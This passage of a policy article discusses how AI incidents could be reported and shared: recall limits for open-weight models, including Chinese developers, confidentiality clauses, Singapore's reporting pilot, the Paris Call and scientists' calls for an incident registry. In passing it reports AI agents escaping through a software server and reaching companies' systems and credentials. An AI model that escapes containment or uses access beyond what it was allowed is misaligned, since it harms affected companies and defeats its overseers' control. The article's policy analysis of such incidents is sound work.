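Developers of open-weight models can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so a warning about its behaviour has to reach the companies that host it and the people who run it. The monitoring system may therefore have to publish sooner and in more detail than it would for a closed model that one company can fix.

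Chinese developers are the hardest to include. It is hard to imagine them joining an American system, since American companies use the Forum's exchange partly to detect Chinese copying, and the Schiff–Banks bill treats Chinese theft of American models as one of the risks that companies may cooperate against. Yet Meserole estimates that similar capabilities appear in foreign models only four to six months after American ones, so Chinese developers may soon have the same accidents.

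Chinese developers could still receive the public notices. A warning that agents have escaped through a software server would help a Chinese developer check its own tests without showing it how to build a better model. Reports from Chinese developers would probably have to go through governments. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese rules already require AI services to report illegal content and some misuse to the authorities, but these duties are not aimed at catastrophic risks. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it had a round-the-clock emergency team and contacts in government agencies for particular dangers.

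Companies harmed by an incident should not have to join a monitoring scheme to hear about it. They need to know which of their systems the agents reached, which credentials to replace and which records to preserve. Confidentiality clauses can prevent this. The Future Society points out that contracts often stop AI developers and their business customers from seeing each other's data. A clause allowing both to share evidence after an incident would cost almost nothing to add.

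Other governments depend heavily on the countries where developers are based. Australia waited about three months to learn of the break-in at its health website. In October, according to The Standard, the Trump administration lifted a block on American developers giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. The block had shown that the US government can cut off even a close ally's access. A monitoring system could reduce this dependence by requiring developers to notify the government of any country where an incident causes harm.

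### International proposals

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot for incident reporting on 28 October, at an online meeting with leaders of other countries. Participants would first agree on common categories of incidents and on what to share, then decide how to collect and exchange the information securely. Wong pointed out that governments and businesses using AI see failures and near misses that developers may not, as The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports. Common categories would be easy to agree on and immediately useful, because a Singaporean bank and an American developer could describe the same failure in the same words.

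On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a pledge to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The Paris Call sets no deadlines, so a company could send an alert months late without breaking the pledge.

In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, went further and called for an international body that would set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking skills and keep a registry of significant security incidents. The Standard reports that they want the registry to become public eventually. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and considers the recent incidents mainly engineering failures. His view is a reason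 to doubt the scientists' wider fears, but it hardly weakens the case for a registry, because engineers also learn from records of failures.

These accounts of Singapore's proposal and the scientists' call don't name a funder, and the Paris Call doesn't appear to name one for its alerts. Governments could probably run Singapore's pilot with officials they already employ, but a registry would need permanent staff to chase missing reports, check those submitted and protect confidential evidence. For comparison, Bollinger and colleagues wanted about $50 million to start their international monitor.
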